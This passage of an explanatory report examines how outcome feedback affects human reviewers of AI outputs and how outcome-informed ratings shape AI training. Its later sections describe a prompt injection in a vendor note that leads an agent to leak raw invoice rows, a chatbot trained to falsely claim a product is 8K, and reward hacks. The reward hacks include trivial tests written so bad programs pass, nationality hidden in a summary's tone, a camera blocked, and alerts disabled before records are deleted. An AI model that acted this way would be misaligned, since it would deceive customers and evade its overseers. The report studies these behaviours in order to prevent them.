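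The change could still be worthwhile. If a miss costs $1,000 and a false alarm $10, as in an earlier example, it saves about $1,800 and costs $360. If a miss costs only $100, it saves $180 and still costs $360. In both cases, the right criterion is the same whether or not the reviewer has just heard about a harm. If the stricter criterion is better, the company should already have asked all ten reviewers to adopt it.

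The total effect also depends on how often bad news arrives. People eventually report half of the company's 60 monthly misses, so in a steady state each reviewer receives about three reports a month. If the reaction to each report lasts three days, as it did in the delivery room, a reviewer will be stricter than usual roughly a quarter of the time. If it lasts a month or longer, the reviewer will be stricter almost all the time. Uneventful approvals may meanwhile make reviewers more lenient, so a company that starts sending news of harm should track its reviewers' rejection rates before and after each report.

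### Judging a decision by its result

News of a harm also reaches managers, who then have to judge the reviewer. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, even when the rater knows everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in a series of experiments. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

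In one case, students rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The risk was the same in both versions of the case, but the students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

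Each student rated both versions, spaced well apart in the sequence. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of the matched pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller. In another experiment, which used gambles for money, the researchers told participants how the rejected option would have turned out. Participants rated the thinking behind the choice as better when the rejected option would have turned out badly.

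*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) removed the problem of memory by showing each person only one version of the bypass case. The 692 online participants first had to answer questions about the case correctly, including one about the risk of death. The bias was between 0.77 and 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count, although that estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08). A manager who sincerely intends to ignore the result may therefore still be influenced by it.

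The outcome also changed participants' views on whether most people would have made the same choice. This is a reason for the company to give colleagues the same output without the result and ask what they would decide. A manager who knows the result would be biased by it when guessing their answers.

Hindsight bias affects people's estimates of probability. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975, in experiments that Baron and Hershey describe. He gave people a scenario with several possible outcomes and told some of them which one had occurred. He asked those people what probability others would give to that outcome if they had the same information but didn't know the result. Their answers were higher than the probabilities given by people who hadn't been told. The facts they considered relevant also depended on the outcome they had been given.

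Both biases can affect the same investigation. Suppose the company wants reviewers to reject anything with more than a 25% chance of doing harm. Reviewers who don't know what happened look at the screen for a deletion and put the chance at 10%, so approval was correct. An investigator who knows that the invoices disappeared thinks any competent reviewer would have said 40%, and so counts the approval as a mistake. That is hindsight bias. Outcome bias can remain even if the investigator accepts the figure of 10%, because the approval still feels worse than an identical one that did no damage. (The percentages are invented.)

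Judging a decision by its result is sometimes justified. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision-maker knew from what the evaluator also knows. If a manager can't find out what was on the reviewer's screen, a bad outcome is reasonable evidence that the screen contained a warning. If the company has saved the screen and the attachments, the outcome adds little evidence about the quality of that decision, but it can still help reviewers estimate how often similar outputs do harm.

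The company can avoid both biases by having an evaluator judge the saved record without knowing the result. This works only if the evaluator also receives approvals that turned out well. An evaluator who receives only cases that ended in harm will soon guess the result.

### Overlooking what the reviewer had to work with

An evaluator can know the outcome, avoid both biases and still be unfair to someone who had a harder job. In *Blaming the Strawless Brickmaker*, Li and Hsee studied how people judge selection decisions, such as which applicants to hire. To judge a recruiter fairly, an evaluator needs to know how many good candidates applied, how many the recruiter had to take and how the chosen ones performed. Across eight studies, evaluators tended to overlook the constraints and rated people who faced tighter ones as worse decision-makers, even when their decisions were as good as others'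 or better.

Both constraints have counterparts in review. The first is the mix of outputs each reviewer receives. Suppose one reviewer receives 20 harmful outputs a month and catches 14, while another has a riskier queue, receives 60 and catches 48. The second reviewer catches 80% instead of 70% but misses 12 instead of six, so a manager who only counts misses will criticise the better reviewer.

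The second constraint is the number of outputs that have to go through. If a team can hold back only 40 outputs per reviewer each month, a reviewer who would normally reject 63 must approve 23 of those. With the same sensitivity, their misses would rise from six to about eight. The limit causes those extra misses, so the person who set it should hear about them.

Time limits and incomplete screens can do the same. A fair report on a reviewer's misses should therefore include the company's best estimate of how many harmful outputs the reviewer received, and any limits on how many outputs they could reject.

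### Accountability for results or for process

Once a company can trace harms to decisions, it has to choose whether to judge reviewers by their results (outcome accountability) or by how they reached their decisions (process accountability).

People who favour judging reviewers by results worry that process rules encourage box-ticking. If the rule is to open every attachment, a reviewer can open them all without reading any, and the log will still show full compliance. Rules also go out of date when a developer replaces the model. Reviewers who are judged by results have a reason to notice this and change their method.

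Those who favour process reply that results are too noisy to judge individuals by, as with the example company's counts of visible misses. They also worry about defensive rejection, in which a reviewer rejects an output to avoid blame rather than because the likely harm justifies it.

A small calculation shows how this could happen even if the company counted results accurately. The best threshold for rejection is

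threshold = a / (a + m)

where a is the cost of a false alarm and m is the cost of a miss. If a miss costs three times as much, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. But reviewers answer only for the errors that come to light. Suppose half of all misses do, as in the example, but only one false alarm in ten. For the reviewer, a false alarm then counts as 0.1 and a miss as 1.5, and the threshold drops to 0.1/1.6, or about 6%. A reviewer who wanted to protect their record would reject an output with a 10% chance of doing harm, although the company would be better off if they approved it.

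There is little direct evidence of how common this is. Nakamura, a member of a Japanese health ministry committee on compensation for patients harmed by cancer drugs, raised a related concern that doctors might avoid giving the drugs because an official ruling of improper use could itself lead to a lawsuit. He cited the warfarin study in support but acknowledged that the situations were not equivalent. The study can't show how much of the doctors' caution came from fear of blame and how much from a changed view of the drug's risks.

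The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues compared outcome and process accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts (outcome), the quality of their reasoning (process), both, or neither. People who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. Those who answered for reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that improved other people's forecasts. People who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for reasoning, and better at sharing knowledge than those who answered only for accuracy.

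An earlier review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock was more favourable to holding people accountable for their process. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The timing matters because people who have to justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it.

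The tournament was an unusually good setting for holding people accountable for outcomes. Forecasters eventually learned the answer to each question they were scored on, and they lost points for too much caution as well as for too little. Reviewers mostly hear about the harms they missed, and they hear late and incompletely, so the tournament is weak evidence for judging them by the harms that happen to surface.

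Planted test items come closer to the tournament's conditions. The company knows which ones are harmful, so it can judge reviewers by their results on both harmful and harmless items, and count needless rejections against them as well as misses. For real outputs, it can have evaluators who don't know what happened judge the reviewers' process from saved records. It should also compare the test results with these process judgments, because if a reviewer follows every step and still misses half the harmful test items, the steps need to change.

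## How should consequences be shown to reviewers?

The most promising format is a regular report to each reviewer that estimates their misses and false alarms, gives the uncertainty of each estimate, and includes a few cases with the evidence the reviewer saw at the time. Nobody seems to have compared formats for people who review AI outputs, so this recommendation is based on evidence from medicine, where feedback usually helps a little and sometimes not at all.

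### What feedback reports achieve in medicine

Health services often measure a clinician's work, compare it with a standard and send the clinician the result, which is called audit and feedback. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a systematic review whose current edition appeared in 2026, covers 292 randomised trials up to June 2020. In the 177 trials that could be pooled, feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians did what was recommended by 6.2 percentage points on average (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median gain was 2.7 points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6, so about a quarter of the measured practices didn't improve. An earlier edition, based on 140 trials, found a median gain of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*.

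Most of these trials measured prescribing or test ordering, and the pooled figures cover what clinicians did rather than what happened to patients, so they are mainly evidence about process feedback. If the example company's reviewers open the attached files before 70% of their approvals, an average gain would raise that to about 76%. The number of misses this prevented would depend on how often the files contain a warning.

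### What breast screening has that AI review lacks

Breast screening is a closer precedent. A radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. Clearing her corresponds to approving an output and recalling her to rejecting it. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* followed 99,013 screened women for two years, and its results look much like those of the invented company:

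| | Screening programme | Example company |
|---|---|---|
| Share with cancer, or harmful | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Share recalled, or rejected | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Share of recalls or rejections that were right | 20% | 22% |
| Share of cancers or harmful outputs caught | 81% | 70% |

The programme could count these results, but a real company would have to estimate most of them. A recalled woman has further tests, so her radiologist can soon learn whether the recall was a false alarm. A rejected output gets no such test, and the nearest substitute is to have specialists judge a random sample of rejections. If the radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, her cancer will probably be diagnosed eventually and recorded in a cancer registry, a database of the diagnoses in a region. *Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall* (Carney, Abraham and colleagues, 2012) describes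 how four US programmes link radiologists' readings to such registries and to laboratory records.

No registry like those for cancer records most of the harm that approved AI outputs do. Such a registry would be hard to build because AI outputs can do many kinds of harm, such as deleting a record, insulting a customer or misleading a patient, whereas cancer has an agreed definition and a laboratory test. Even a good registry is slow. In the Belgian region of Flanders, 62.9% of the cancers that surfaced between screenings appeared in the second year after a screening, according to *Flemish breast cancer screening programme*.

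Radiologists can be in much the same position as AI reviewers. Adcock (2004) notes in *Initiative to Improve Mammogram Interpretation* that they often don't know whether a patient whose mammogram they read was diagnosed with cancer. Adcock, who was head of radiology at the health provider Kaiser Permanente Colorado, began counting each doctor's missed cancers in 1995. California Healthline's *New York Times Examines Practice of ‘Keeping Score’ of Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the team missed a third fewer cancers seven years later. But Adcock had also dismissed several doctors and reassigned others, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from feedback.

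### Single cases or totals

Reviewers can learn from a single case what harm looks like, which may improve their sensitivity. But one case is poor evidence of how common the harm is, and reviewers may overreact to it. Totals don't help reviewers recognise harmful outputs, but they are better for correcting false beliefs about rates, such as the belief that nearly every rejection prevents harm. Correcting those beliefs helps reviewers set a sensible criterion.

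Carney and colleagues tested a programme built mainly on totals. They randomly assigned US radiologists to take a one-hour online course either immediately or later. The course showed them their own recall rates, detection rates and other results next to national benchmarks and their peers' results. It also covered the rarity of cancer and the fear of lawsuits. The course didn't reduce recalls. In the nine months after it, the odds that a radiologist in the first group would recall a woman were 12% higher, relative to the comparison group and after adjustment (95% interval 0% to 27%). The main comparison included only 31 radiologists, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

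Researchers from Johns Hopkins and Columbia used individual cases instead. Radiologists discussed recalls and reviewed the cases of women they had recalled, including the results of later tests and biopsies, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Simple interventions decrease screening mammography recall rates*. AuntMinnie's *Simple interventions reduce mammography recall rates* reports a statistically significant fall in recalls from the period before. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the fall came from reviewing cases and how much from knowing that the department wanted fewer recalls.

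Practice cases may also help. In *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, Chen, James and colleagues (2023) studied an optional set of 60 mammograms designed to teach UK readers which features don't need a recall. In the study, 317 readers took ordinary test sets before and after the practice set, and they recalled significantly fewer women in the later test set.

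A fall in recalls doesn't prove that radiologists have learned anything. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019), five radiologists read 200 mammograms, 20 of them abnormal, while keeping to set recall rates. When they had to recall fewer cases, they caught a smaller share of the abnormal ones. A company that told its reviewers only about their false alarms could likewise cause them to miss more bad outputs.

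A rise in catches can also mislead. *Value of audits in breast cancer screening quality assurance programmes* reports that the share of cancers caught rose from 64.5% to 71.6% over four series of Dutch audits. But recalls rose from 0.66% to 1.58% of women, and false alarms roughly tripled, from about 3.3 to 10.4 per 1,000. Applying the formulas for d′ and c to these figures shows that the criterion fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 and d′ from about 3.1 to 2.9. These programme-wide figures suggest that the readers became more willing to recall women without getting better at telling which women had cancer.

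Dutch auditors now plot the two relevant quantities against each other, using the relation

cancers caught per woman screened = recall rate × share of recalls that find cancer

Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance and provide recommendations*, give two extreme cases from 2014, both for women attending their first screening. One group of radiologists recalled 12.4% of the women, and 4.9% of those recalled had cancer, or 6.1 per 1,000 women screened. Another group recalled 3.6%, and 23.7% of those had cancer, or 8.6 per 1,000 screened. The groups screened different women, so the second wasn't necessarily more skilled, but anyone who saw only the recall rates might have thought the first was more careful.

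### At once or in batches

Reviewers can more easily connect a harm with their decision if they hear about it immediately. But immediate reports come one harm at a time, before anyone has finished investigating, which makes overreaction more likely and sometimes leads to the wrong person being blamed. Monthly batches give investigators time and show each harm alongside the month's other results, but reviewers wait longer for feedback.

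BreastScreen Australia combines the two. In interviews for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, radiologists described a monthly list of biopsy results that they can look up woman by woman. Every three months, they each also receive a report showing how many mammograms they read, their recall rate, and the cancers they found and missed. New radiologists must complete 2,000 practice readings before they report alone. A company could similarly have new reviewers judge past outputs with known results, and show them the answers within seconds.

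It isn't clear whether a company should send reports monthly or quarterly. *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions* describes how the earlier Cochrane analysis linked repeated feedback to larger gains, but the current analysis links it to smaller gains. Both findings come from comparing trials that differed in other ways, so the differences in gains may have had other causes. For example, researchers might have repeated feedback more often when a habit was hard to change.

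If harm is still happening, the company shouldn't wait for the next report. It can immediately tell everyone to stop approving a certain type of deletion, and investigate before deciding whether the original approval was a mistake.

### The reviewer, the team or the person who sets the rules

Individual feedback shows whose decisions need to change. According to Cochrane, feedback had larger effects when it measured a clinician's own practice rather than the team's. It also worked better when it compared the clinician with top performers or a benchmark and included a plan for improvement. But in AI review, individual counts are noisy. About 32 of an average reviewer's misses at the example company become visible over a year, and chance alone could easily make that 22 or 43. Reviewers who look like top performers on such a count may just be lucky, so a fixed benchmark is the safer comparison.

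Pooling the ten reviewers' results gives about 315 visible misses a year, with a margin of error of only 11%. It also lets reviewers learn from each other's misses. But reviewers may assume that a team result is about somebody else.

The Dutch audits illustrate the problem. Every three years, auditors give each group of radiologists its combined results and recommend changes to its recall rate. Geertse and colleagues could check what followed 24 recommendations. The recall rate moved in the recommended direction after 17 of them, and in 11 of those 17 cases the group met the target within a year. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, because a group with an unusually high rate one year tends to have a more typical one later. Geertse and colleagues don't claim that the audits caused the changes. They suggest that group results may be too indirect for individual radiologists, and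 that the recommendations lacked advice on how to reach the target.

A company can give feedback to more than one recipient. *Audit feedback on reading performance of screening mammograms* reports an international survey in which 14 of the 17 responding screening programmes gave feedback to readers and 12 gave it to facilities, so at least nine gave it to both. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish the people who check individual outputs from those who redesign the system and those who enforce the rules. When a reviewer misses an error in an output that most colleagues would also have approved, the company should tell whoever designed the approval screen.

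If feedback goes only to managers, they can correct a bad threshold or an impossible time limit, but the reviewers learn nothing about recognising harm. Who delivers the feedback may also matter, since the earlier Cochrane analysis found it less effective when it came from a regulator. This suggests that a respected senior reviewer should deliver it rather than the compliance department.

### With or without the original evidence

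A report of harm is quick to read, but if it leaves out the evidence, reviewers have to guess what they overlooked. Showing them the saved screen from their original review lets them see what they could have noticed, but it can also lead to hindsight bias. The company can reduce this bias by showing the evidence first, asking the reviewer to decide again, and only then revealing the result.

When a cancer surfaces between screenings, UK screening programmes look back at the earlier image and classify it as normal or benign, uncertain, suspicious, or impossible to classify. *Audit and root-cause analysis of classification 2 and 3 interval cancers* (Cox and Powell, 2014) found 220 such cancers among 93,296 screened women, of which 52 had an uncertain or suspicious earlier image. A programme that treated all 220 as reading errors would blame its radiologists for many cancers they had no clear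 reason to suspect. A company could similarly classify its known misses by whether the reviewer's screen gave a reason to reject.

### Showing the likely consequence before approval

A company can also describe the likely consequence before the decision, when the reviewer can still prevent it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that does this, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

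In their example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't connect it with the earlier step. To make that connection, monitoring software records what the agent actually does and where each file's contents came from. A new file inherits the sources of everything the agent used to make it:

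L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ …

where L is the set of original sources. The approval screen quotes the user's restriction and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer has to judge whether that breaks the restriction.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for 960 decisions in total. The last two columns of the table show d′ and c, calculated from the pooled results.

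| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests rejected | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 percentage points from the first interface to the last, and almost three-quarters of that fall came from adding information. The full log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of organising those facts around the consequence. After adjustment, the ledger's advantage was 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may have had no advantage over the log. When a violation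 depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

Participants became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but also more suspicious. If the error rates in the table held at the example company, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about 62 more harmful outputs a month and block about 570 more harmless ones. Each reviewer would also spend nearly five more hours a month on decisions. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because only 2% of the company's outputs are harmful and reviewers could get used to approving.

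The ledger's statement is a forecast rather than outcome feedback, because it describes what an action would do before the action is taken. It can be wrong. In a separate test, the monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence on six. The volunteers saw only correct statements, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study of whether people notice deliberately wrong ones.

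The company could test these forecasts against later outcomes. It would save each statement with the decision, then check whether the file contained the raw rows, whether the auditor received them and whether any harm followed. It would also need to replay or adjudicate a random sample of rejected actions, because most of the warnings that reviewers believed were about actions they rejected.

If the forecast includes a probability, the company can use the Brier score:

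Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast can be scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the outcome, which is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the action does harm and 0.04 if it doesn't. Because harm is rare, a program that forecast 2% for every output would average about 0.02, so a useful forecast has to score lower than that. Reviewers who saw past forecasts next to the outcomes could learn how far to trust new forecasts.

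Reviewers also need to know how far to trust their own judgment. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing agents without constant oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also raised their false confidence. This doesn't always happen. Confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the full log (Brier scores of 0.143 and 0.164, where lower is better). A company that introduces a faster interface could ask reviewers how sure they are about a random sample of their decisions and compare their answers with later verdicts.

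### A sample monthly report

The report below is for one of the example company's ten reviewers. A month's results are too few to be informative, so the estimates use the past 12 months:

- People reported harm from 32 of the reviewer's approvals. Correcting for late and missing reports gives about 73 misses, or six a month.
- Specialists judged a random sample of 76 rejections and found 59 harmless. That is 78%, or about 49 of the 63 outputs the reviewer rejects each month.

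The ranges allow for chance but are based on the assumptions that people eventually report half of all misses and that the specialists are right. The company set the targets in advance and included both kinds of error so that nobody can meet them just by becoming stricter or more lenient.

The software picks two cases at random, one from the misses confirmed that month and one from the adjudicated false alarms. This keeps managers from choosing the most dramatic case. The reviewer sees the original evidence and decides again before the rest of the case appears.

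*Report for June: 1,000 outputs reviewed, 937 approved, 63 rejected*

| Monthly average | Estimate | 95% range | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 6 | 4 to 9 | 5 or fewer |
| False alarms | 49 | 43 to 55 | 45 or fewer |
| Catches | 14 | 8 to 20 | 15 or more |
| Share of harmful outputs caught | 70% | 57% to 80% | 75% or more |

*Every target lies within its range, so these figures don't show that you are above or below any of them. In June we confirmed three misses from earlier approvals. Specialists judged six of your rejections and found one catch and five false alarms.*

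| | Case 1: miss | Case 2: false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| How we chose it | At random from three confirmed misses | At random from five adjudicated false alarms |
| Proposed action | Close 310 inactive customer accounts | Email a customer about a replacement order |
| Your decision | Approved, 12 May | Rejected, 9 June |
| Evidence at the time | The attached list, which you didn't open, showed 14 accounts awaiting refunds | The order number didn't match, but the order history explained why |
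| Result | 14 refunds failed, and a customer complained on 11 June | A specialist judged the email correct; nobody sent it, so its real effect is unknown |
| Colleagues who saw the same evidence without the result | Four of five approved | Two of five rejected |
| What to change | Open the list before approving account closures. We have asked the design team to show pending refunds on the approval screen | Check the order history when numbers don't match |

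## What changes when reviews informed by outcomes are used to train the AI?

Training on ratings that reflect outcomes can make a model more truthful, but can also teach it to produce outcomes that look good by methods nobody understands. The evidence for both effects comes from small experiments with simplified tasks, and the researchers disagree about whether raters should see the outcome of the output they are rating. No published study seems to have trained a model on the decisions of reviewers who had learned from their own past results, so we don't know how a report like the one in the previous section would affect the AI.

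### How a rating becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots on people's judgements. It has three steps:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one.
2. The developer builds a reward model, a program that scores answers, and adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to score higher.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

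The second step usually assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^[r(B) − r(A)])

where r is the score. If A scores two points more than B, raters should prefer A 88% of the time. The third step maximises

average of [ r(answer) − β × log( p(answer) / p₀(answer) ) ]

where p is the chatbot's current probability of giving an answer and p₀ is its probability before this training. The second term penalises the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty.

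Neither formula includes what happened after the answer. An answer that makes raters expect a good result will score well even if the result is bad. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards chatbots for raising people's expectations by inventing advantages and playing down drawbacks.

In one of their examples, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see product details that the customer can't. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have 8K resolution, but the details for B ($1,010) don't give its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B was 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with the researchers' method recommended C.

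### Rating after a simulated outcome

In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the developer shows the rater a simulated outcome of the conversation before asking for a rating. The outcome is simulated because letting people suffer real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical. A world model, a program that predicts what would happen next, generates the simulation.

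The difference between the two kinds of rating can be written as

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as B having 8K resolution, and U(s) is how well the customer's purchase turns out in that state. The customer assigns s a probability of b(s) after the conversation, and the world model assigns it w(s). The chatbot can change b(s) by what it tells the customer, but it can't change w(s) if the world model never sees the conversation.

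Liang and colleagues set the utility at 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose B has a 20% chance of being 8K (an invented figure):

| Chatbot's answer | Customer buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is 8K | B | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| C is 8K, and B's resolution isn't listed | C | 0.94 | 0.94 |

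The honest answer scores slightly below 1 because the customer overpays for C if B turns out to be 8K. A rater who shares the customer's expectations slightly prefers the false answer, but a rater who sees likely outcomes strongly prefers the honest one.

This works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. If the world model were given the conversation and treated those claims as true, the simulated customer would get an 8K picture at home, and the false answer would score 1 again. The developer therefore leaves the conversation out of the world model's instructions, so that the chatbot's claims can affect what the customer chooses but not the result of that choice.

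The world model can be inaccurate without giving the chatbot a reason to lie, because the model's errors are the same whatever the chatbot tells the customer. But large errors can still give the wrong answer a higher score. If the world model wrongly assigned B a 95% chance of being 8K, the false answer would have a hindsight value of 0.90 and the honest one 0.72.

The training procedure has six steps:

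1. A program creates a scenario with three products, each with a price and eight features, and a customer with a requirement.
2. The chatbot talks to a simulated customer who can't see the features.
3. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
4. The world model simulates the outcome, such as the television turning out not to be 8K.
5. A simulated rater compares two such interactions, including their outcomes, and picks the better one.
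6. The developer trains the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, as both the rater and the world model. The chatbots were smaller Llama models. In one simulated test, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. The chatbot trained with hindsight simulation had a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when they used the chatbot's own smaller model as the world model, which suggests that the simulation doesn't have to be very good for a task like this.

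### A test with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person took part in one of ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used the RLHF chatbot and half used the RLHS one. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

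| Average | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The averages and standard deviations in the paper imply that about half of the RLHF chatbot's users bought something that didn't meet their requirement, compared with roughly 5% to 15% of the RLHS chatbot's users. A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good.

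With the RLHF chatbot, people's immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with how well their purchases turned out, whereas the correlation was significant with the RLHS chatbot. Training on immediate ratings may therefore make those ratings less useful for checking the model later.

The study is direct evidence that training on hindsight ratings can produce a chatbot that serves people better. The statistical tests probably overstate the precision of the results. They seem to treat all 200 people as independent, but those people shared ten scenarios and received answers the chatbots had generated in advance. Still, the difference in both hindsight ratings and true utility was consistent across scenarios.

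The study doesn't show that outcomes made anyone a better rater. The participants tested chatbots that the researchers had already trained, and each person took part only once.

### What the simulation leaves out

All the training tasks were consultations with customers choosing products, restaurants or online courses. The outcome was easy to simulate because it mostly depended on whether a listed feature met the customer's requirement. The models were small and are now old. Liang and colleagues report that training on these tasks alone improved results on general tests of truthfulness, but some of the gains were small. On one set of tests for made-up facts, average accuracy was 0.50 after RLHS, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.44 before either kind of training.

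They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold in several stages. Their own theory shows how much a short simulation could miss. If the simulation covers the first N + 1 periods, the error in comparing two chatbots' utility is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a period, and γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. If a period is a week and γ is 0.9, a four-week simulation omits periods with 66% of the total weight (0.9⁴). An agent that deletes customer records could therefore look harmless in a simulation that ends before the annual audit. The formula also covers only the length of the simulation, and a longer one may be less accurate.

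The raters were simulated as well. To check them, the researchers asked 30 people to compare two shops in each of ten scenarios. The AI rater agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But an AI rater that agreed with the majority in only 80% of all scenarios would still have about an 11% chance of agreeing in all ten. The researchers don't mention outcomes when they describe this check, so it may not show whether people and the AI rater agree in hindsight.

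A chatbot can also get good ratings in hindsight by omitting information. In a failure case published by Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One cost $950 and another $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight simulation mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and it had adjustable racks, so the outcome looked good. The simulation showed how the purchase turned out but not what the other dishwashers were like. Reviewers who get selective feedback also don't learn what the alternatives were like.

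A company could use the same idea when its reviewers rate an AI agent's proposed actions for training. For actions such as database changes, the company could replay each one in a sandbox instead of using a world model to predict the result. The rater would see this result only to inform the rating, unlike a consequence shown before approval. But if the agent's own description of the action influenced the replay, the same incentive to make false claims would return.

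### Why a good outcome can be a bad reward

Outcomes can also mislead a developer, because a model can learn to reward hack, which means getting a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks from multi-step ones. A false claim about a television is a single-step hack. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might switch off the alerts that tell accountants about missing invoices, and later delete the records the invoices belong to. Nobody would complain, so the work would look successful.

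Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this because it gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. The model learns to choose the action that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. Switching off the alerts earns nothing at the time, but it gets credit for the later deletion that nobody noticed.

Farquhar and colleagues propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which rewards each action separately:

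reward = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward. The approval, rᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. Under MONA, switching off the alerts earns a reward only if the overseer thinks it will help. If they see no good reason for the step, it goes unrewarded, even if they haven't detected the plan behind it.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards:

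- *Programming.* A model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by bad programs that passed them. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on better tests that it hadn't seen.
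- *Loans.* A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of identical applications, the summary of a Welsh teacher's finances was favourable, while that of an English teacher's stressed how little money she had left. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions.
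- *A grid game.* An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. When the training looked far enough ahead, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both. The MONA agent didn't.

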